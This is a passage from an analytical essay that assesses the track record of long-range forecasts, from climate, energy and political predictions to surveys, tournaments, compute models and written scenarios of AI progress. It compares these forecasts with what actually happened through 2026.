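The timing doesn't fit the roadmap explanation well, either. American chip makers held their first industry-wide roadmap workshops in 1987. In Flamm's figures, memory prices fell by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, before the roadmaps, and by about 20% a year from 1985 to 1994. They then fell by 64% a year from late 1995 to late 1998. Trade disputes and swings in demand also affected prices, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the roadmaps, but they make it unlikely that coordination alone kept the trend going.

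A warning can prevent the outcome it forecasts. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict them. Anyone who scored the warning as an unconditional forecast of severe ozone loss would count it as a failure. Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated warming partly because it did not anticipate the treaty's restrictions.

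Reactions to forecasts bias the record by making industrial targets look more accurate, and warnings less accurate, than if nobody had acted on them. Scorers can adjust for the reaction to a warning when they understand the underlying mechanism, as they do with ozone chemistry, but they can't do so confidently for Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Is the comparison fair?

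The table sets the main records side by side.

| Kind of forecast | Horizon | Baseline | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, climate models | 16 to 40 years | No change | Average skill 0.69 | Assumed forcing; no ocean delay in some early models |
| American energy use in 2000 | 21 to 37 years | No change | 37 to 95% too high; skill below −2 for the 1972 official forecast | Assumption that energy use would keep pace with the economy |
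| Costs of goods already getting cheaper, extended trends | Up to 20 years | Rival formulas | Typically off by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty | Runs of good or bad years; trends that end |
| Solar costs, energy models | 10 years | Long-run trend | Skill about −2.8 | Limits on growth and minimum costs built into the models |
| Inventions by 2000, Kahn and Wiener | 33 years | None will arrive | Skill about −0.2 | Overconfidence, especially outside computing |
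| General political questions, experts | Mostly up to 5 years | The recent past continues | Worse than the baseline | Overconfidence |
| New nuclear powers, specialists | 25 years | Base rate | Skill about 0.5 | Too much weight on Iran and Iraq |
| Border changes, experts | 25 years | Base rate | Skill about 0.1 | Low probabilities for changes that happened |

The rows in the table can't serve as a ranking, because their baselines and questions differ, and the better results come from favourable questions. Hausfather and colleagues scored old climate models on global average temperature because most of the models reported it and its measurement record is among the longest and most accurate. The same models would probably have done worse on local rainfall. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects on which forecasters had some chance of success, and the technology studies mostly cover products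 that became cheaper.

Difficulty matters just as much within a subject. Tetlock and colleagues think expertise would have added almost nothing if every question had been as hard as those about Iran. The skill of 0.5 therefore describes how specialists did on one particular list of countries.

Chance also limits how accurately some questions can be forecast, however much the forecaster knows. Tetlock and colleagues compare a good political forecaster to a structural engineer who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can judge how the slope and soil affect the risk. If each of many houses has exactly a 30% chance of sliding, an engineer who knows this will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and no one can do better without knowing more than the true risk. Warming over 30 years depends much less on chance, so a climate model can come much closer to a perfect score.

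The studies also measure skill differently. The climate study compares typical errors, while skill based on Brier scores compares squared errors, which makes the same improvement look larger. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' skill against a "no change" forecast is about 0.58 in squared terms. Taking the square root of both forecasts' Brier scores first, to match the climate method, reduces it to about 0.35. The same adjustment lowers the experts' skill on borders from 0.35 to 0.19. The climate models' average skill of 0.69 is therefore further ahead of the experts' than the unadjusted scores suggest, although part of the gap comes from chance in political events.

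These objections make it uncertain how much better the climate models did than the nuclear specialists, but they do little to excuse the energy forecasts of the 1970s or the list of inventions for 2000, which did worse than rules as simple as "no change" and "none of these will exist". Hard questions don't explain why those forecasts did worse, because the rules were applied to the same questions.

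Long-range forecasts also take so long to test that the results cover older methods rather than the ones people use today. Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, found that one early climate forecast had skill and thought it reasonable to expect at least as much from newer models. But no one can yet check the newer models over several decades. Political forecasting has the same problem, since the specialists of 1988 worked without the training and practice that later tournaments offered.

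Forecasts of rare events are also hard to judge because history happens only once. Tetlock and colleagues point out that no one can tell whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was close to zero or as high as 5%. Even at 5% a year, there would be a 28% chance of no war in those 25 years. The specialists who gave low probabilities scored well, but they would have scored just as well if the risk had been high and the world had been lucky.

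## How have experts' and superforecasters' predictions of AI progress turned out?

The pioneers of AI expected faster progress than they got, but since about 2022 most researchers and superforecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Apart from the early predictions and a 2016 survey, nearly all the scored forecasts were for less than four years ahead, so they are only indirect evidence about long-range forecasting.

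### Predictions from the first decades

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" (the line is usually quoted from a 1965 reprint). He was wrong, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions, found the claim less extravagant in context. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in operating heavy machinery, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face service. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which ended up taking forty.

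The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. In a famous quotation from a 1970 magazine article, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser doubts the quotation because Minsky denied saying it and the article contains many obvious errors.

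A 1972 survey is better evidence than famous quotations because it includes cautious researchers. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so nearly three in five had been too optimistic. Muehlhauser found that most AI researchers had become wary of such predictions by the mid-1970s.

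### Two surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives reasons for and against trusting the answers. Tetlock's political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation, and scientific breakthroughs are hard to predict. But progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been regular over long periods, and averaging many people's forecasts usually improves accuracy.

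The blogger Scott Alexander graded the researchers' answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and thought they were about right. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median date, and six had come later or were overdue. The median date for AI to write a high-school history essay was 2023, and he judged that AI reached that milestone that year.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 740 researchers, nearly all of them new. This time nine milestones arrived early and none arrived late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. Some had already happened when the survey was taken, such as an AI beating top poker players in 2019, which the median researcher expected in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

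Alexander suspects that many researchers estimated how many years away a milestone felt instead of predicting a date. If "about six years" sounds right for a hard but not hopeless problem, people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the event comes in 2023, the 2016 forecast looks much better than the 2022 one, though both came from the same guess. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved back by three years. It would have moved back by six if researchers had kept the same distance, and not at all if they had kept the same date.

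The 2016 group's good marks also depended on when Alexander checked their forecasts. The group had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, but AI did so by 2026.

The wording of a question also changed the answers. When Grace's team surveyed researchers in 2016, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. For every occupation, it was 2138. In the 2023 survey, the two dates were 2047 and 2116. Since two similar questions produced answers 69 to 77 years apart, the researchers probably don't have a settled forecast.

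### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. These 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

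Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome that occurred. MATH is a set of school competition problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
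| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

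In all six cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat "the trend continues".

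The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, so neither the more worried nor the less worried forecasters had a better record. This was a weak test, however, because there were only 38 questions and participants were so similar in accuracy that luck could easily hide a real link.

More questions come due in 2030. For one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

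### A good year for forecasting benchmarks

Other forecasters did much better on AI benchmarks, though they were predicting only one year ahead. At the end of 2024, 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. They weren't typical, since most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

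Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results. The table adds a skill score, which compares the forecasts with a prediction of "no change". The table's starting scores include those of o3, an OpenAI model whose results the organisers added partway through the survey.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
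| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 |

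The forecasters were worse at predicting real-world effects than test scores. Many assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure was also out of date, though tripling the correct one would still have given only $19 billion. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and OpenAI did. Many doubted that a model could give a non-expert much help.

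As in the Persuasion Tournament, people's long-range beliefs made little difference to how accurate their short-range forecasts were. Those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began repeatedly surveying the same people about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

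The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared his own and others' forecasts with 18 months of progress.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
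|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most panellists) | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
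| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

The third row measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on this measure, close to the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and that experts had done somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd chose the questions and had previously argued for fast progress, so his ranking of the groups is less reliable than the individual forecasting errors, which anyone can check.

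Bold public predictions have a poorer record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five whose deadlines have passed, and only the Mathematical Olympiad gold came true on time. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The list is short, hand-picked and anonymous. But *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Grading their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at 65% of the pace it described, and later at about 75%.

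### A Millennium Prize problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems as the most important open questions in the field. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026 AI solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast for AI solving a problem of this rank |
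|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Median of 27 years, or about 2050 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Expert panel | 2025 | 60% by 2040, including substantial help from AI |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% during 2026 |

Between the 2023 figure, reported by VentureBeat, and the 2024 figure, reported by Todd, the researchers' predicted date moved about four years later and stayed close to thirty years away, even though AI was getting better at mathematics. That looks like the habit Alexander noticed in the earlier surveys. The researchers estimated that the solution would take thirty years, but it came in less than two.

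The panel's forecast isn't wrong in the same way, since 2026 is before 2040. But if the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year, which gives less than a 10% chance by September 2026. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Computer scientists had long seen such a result as a far-off warning sign. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem.

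### When will AI match professionals?

Few of these surprises have moved the panel's long-range dates close to the present. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes solution. The organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

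The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% of cases in which such AI doesn't arrive this century. If we include them, an expert with these views would give such AI a 50% chance of having arrived only once the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That happens between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years.

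In spring 2026, superforecasters most often expected AI's impact by 2040 to match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Nine months earlier, they had most often chosen "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. The change brought them closer to the experts, who had always expected more.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have meanwhile become good at forecasting other things, and several are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time.

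Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes this, partly because the human forecasts date from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, it also objects that some questions the benchmark classes as tests of judgment, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a good database. Nobody has checked whether the best systems forecast independently or mostly repeat prediction market prices.

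Results from other contests are consistent with the benchmark's, though. In spring 2026 ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus by 1.25 points a question, a margin that could easily be luck. A year earlier the margin had been 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reversed his view from a year before that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He thinks the systems' main advantage is speed, since a model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

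These contests mostly ask about events weeks or months away. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, than on ordinary ones. This is a serious weakness for projections, because a government choosing a policy needs to know what would follow from each option.

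AI systems have also misjudged AI progress. The best AI forecasters, like the best human forecasters, gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because the methods that work elsewhere seem to fail on it.

### Why were the forecasts too slow?

Todd's main explanation is that the trend changed. Benchmark scores began rising faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old and new trends. The new trend continued. He also misread the scales. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who adds two points each time will forecast scores that are far too low.

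Epoch AI found that several forecasters who underestimated AI progress on Cybench had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed, not from a trend. Better extrapolation would have helped them, but it would not have corrected the revenue forecasts, since forecasts that extended past growth were also too low.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. That would make the surveys' predicted dates too early, so it doesn't explain why the recent ones were too late.

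According to Alexander, some specialists don't think the missed forecasts need explaining. One surge in AI can raise scores in mathematics, coding and reading together, so several misses may be one piece of bad luck. If the four AI outcomes in the Persuasion Tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If one surge drove them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

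Bad luck is a reasonable defence of the 2022 forecasts, but a weaker one for those made in 2025 and 2026, because many forecasters still underestimated AI progress after seeing it exceed earlier expectations.

### Where caution was right

Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament and found that participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

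Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. This is weak evidence of skill, because predicting no change would have given the same answer.

Whether AI's effect on GDP counts as small also depends on what the forecaster meant. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for about half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came largely from spending on data centres and equipment, which raises GDP before AI makes any worker more productive.

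## How have models and written scenarios of AI's course turned out?

Some forecasters calculate AI's course instead of asking people for a date. They estimate how much computation human-level AI would need and when companies could afford it, or they extend a measured trend in AI's abilities. A few write dated scenarios of the coming years. The best-known model based on computation was close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated how fast training would become more efficient, so its date of about 2053 now looks late. The written scenarios have been more accurate about technology than about politics. Nobody can yet score any of these forecasts on its main claim, the date when AI matches people.

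### Computers as fast as a brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion calculations a second. He extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Kurzweil made the same argument in 1999 with a much higher estimate, 20 quadrillion calculations a second, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2019.

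Hardware reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10 trillion calculations a second, earlier than he predicted. Supercomputers did so soon after 2000, and graphics cards costing under $1,000 did so in about 2017. Kurzweil's date was too early, since a card at that price in 2019 had less than a thousandth of the speed he expected. The two men's estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings, so choosing one over the other could shift a forecast by decades.

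Both men also left out training, which a fast computer needs before it can do anything intelligent and which takes far more computation than running the system afterwards. The 2017 graphics card matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person.

### The biological anchors model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report estimating when companies would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of the report, Cotra began by estimating how much computation the human brain performs, then how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that performs as much.

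There are different ways to make the comparison with biology, so she took a weighted average of several "anchors". For some, she assumed that an AI could learn from tasks lasting seconds, and for others that it would need practice at tasks lasting years. The most demanding anchor was all the computation done by animals' brains over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms.

She then forecast how quickly companies would close the gap between that requirement and what they could already do. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Three trends would raise the figure:

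growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computation. Halving the computation that a task needs is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Like the energy forecasts, the formula multiplies growth rates, so a small yearly error compounds.

### One bad input

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's model with what happened, drawing on a 2025 check by John Crox. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her big error was on algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be about 30% a year but was actually about 200%.

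Effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year in the model but 10.7-fold a year in reality. Over five years, the first rate gives a 600-fold increase and the second a 140,000-fold increase. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two rates, measured in logarithms.

Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The table gives rough dates by which steady growth from 2020 would close it.

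| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year the trillionfold increase is complete |
|---|---|---|
| As the model assumed | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Actual growth in physical computation, assumed algorithmic progress | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Assumed growth in physical computation, actual algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Both actual | 10.7× | 2032 |

The model's median date was later, about 2053, partly because Cotra expected growth in spending to slow. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the date forward to 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030.

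Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She reduced the figure because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, and she thought progress towards general AI would be slower. Later work found that progress at the frontier was much faster than progress on matching AlexNet, because matching an old result is an easy problem on which most of the gains have already been made. Even the unreduced 68% would have left the rough date above at 2038.

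She had warned readers that, of the model's four components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", but the headline numbers did not reflect this. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she had entered algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices as single fixed values, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

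In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, before most of this evidence arrived. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She moved her dates because she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, thought training on short tasks might be enough to produce it, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

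### Was the method sound?

Alexander is fairly hopeful, because correcting one or two numbers in a six-year-old model produces a date that people now find plausible. He also thinks the odd anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the most sensible one, based on a human brain practising tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole approach at the time. He thought that guesses about a process nobody understood would have no connection to reality, and that researchers would find a new method long before the 2050s. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* defends his view. It compares the cancelling anchors to an economist's growth forecast that ranges from the second coming to an alien landing, and argues that nobody would trust the middle of that range just because the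 ends balanced. It also argues that Yudkowsky's new method arrived in 2024, when companies began to get better answers by letting models reason for longer. Alexander thinks that change was too small to count as the new method Yudkowsky had in mind.

Their disagreement can't be settled yet, because the anchors, the model's estimates of how much computation human-level AI needs, are the only part of it that no one has tested. The growth rates can be compared with outcomes. The recalculated date of 2030 agrees with an opinion held in 2026, which is weaker support than an event would be. That spring, the expert panel's median date for AI that beats top professionals was still 2050.

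The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist came closest of the critics, arguing that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two loosely estimated numbers. He mainly criticized the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures what AI systems can do, rather than the computing power that goes into them, using the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced this measure in 2025 and defines it as the time a human expert would need for a task that the AI completes at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how success falls as the human time rises. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures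 task difficulty, not how long the AI runs, and an AI may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and the best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. This 1,800-fold rise is nearly 11 doublings in six years, which gives the paper's headline rate of one doubling every seven months.

AI time horizons have since grown faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its task set in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. It also charted a possible slowdown, in which the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of the year. At the stricter 80% success rate, the horizon reached about three hours in April 2026. In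 October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

The formula for extending the trend is:

future horizon = horizon today × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that in four years AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He assumed that the length of task AI could handle this reliably would double every 170 days. That is about a 390-fold increase over four years, so he must have started from about 26 minutes. At the same rate, the length would have reached about 70 minutes by April 2026. The measured length was nearly three times that, although part of the gap may come from METR's change of tasks.

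Starting again from 3.1 hours in April 2026, the length of tasks AI can do must double 5.75 more times to reach a month of work (167 hours).

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 40 | August 2029 |
| 4 months | 23 | March 2028 |
| 3.5 months | 20 | December 2027 |

Measurements of time horizons are imprecise. *The Autonomous Frontier* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a difference of three and a half doublings, or about a year's progress at the recent pace.

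The tasks are also narrow. They involve software, start from clear instructions and have results that METR can check, so a month on METR's scale may not correspond to a month of an employee's work. A test also can't measure horizons much longer than its longest tasks, and timing an expert on each of those takes days. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

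Some forecasters doubt that the length of tasks AI can complete should follow a straight line even on a logarithmic scale. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports a common argument that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should need little extra skill to manage several months. Each doubling would then take less time than the one before.

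### A story about 2026, written in 2021

During a weekend workshop in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. It is probably the best-regarded forecast of its kind. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sorted the main claims in Kokotajlo's forecast by subject and found that the technical ones mostly held up and the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

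| Claims that held up | Claims that did not |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, then act as agents | A large surge in AI propaganda |
| By 2023, revenue is high enough to repay training runs costing over $100 million | The internet splits into separate ideological systems, such as a Christian one |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Censorship by AI and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles |
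| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | AI persuasion shifts people's political views |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | |

Kokotajlo accepts most of this. He told the magazine *Asterisk* that propaganda had grown, but less than he had feared, and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

The tally can't be treated as a score, because Nardo picked the claims after the outcomes were known and gave no baseline. Kokotajlo also wrote a story, so there were no probabilities to work with. One of the "technical" hits, chatbots that talk about feelings, depends at least as much on culture as on technology. Still, the hits include specific claims that few people were making in 2021, and the figure for the largest training run could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten. The political misses all overstated how much AI would change what people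 believe and read, while the surveys underestimated what AI could do.

Nardo's explanation is that people can forecast capabilities by trusting a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but have no such line for how a government or the public will react. The record of political experts in Tetlock's studies is consistent with this.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over all the coding at the leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) follows by the end of the year.

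Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of the scenario by calculating a pace for each number they had forecast. A pace of 100% means reality kept up with the scenario, and 50% means it moved half as fast. The overall pace of 65% they reported depends on how they averaged. Combining predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions, which they thought was a worse method, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The later figure, also 75%, comes from a preliminary analysis in July 2026 that used more data.

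| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| China centralises its AI labs and computing | By mid-2026 | Labs still competing in December 2026 |

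The accuracy of the scenario's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon depends on whether it is graded against the model behind the scenario or the graph the team shared. Progress ran at 1.04 times the model's pace, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The two differ because the graph contained an error. Readers who relied on the graph would have judged the forecast too fast, though progress was roughly on the model's schedule.

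The scenario has AI take over research during 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeover would run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The team expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so it preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The forecasters have moved their own dates in both directions. By late 2025, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo had pushed autonomous AI research back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to around 2034. In the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, a large change in one quarter for a forecast only a few years long. An automated coder is an AI that a leading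 company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. The date moved partly because the team cut its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

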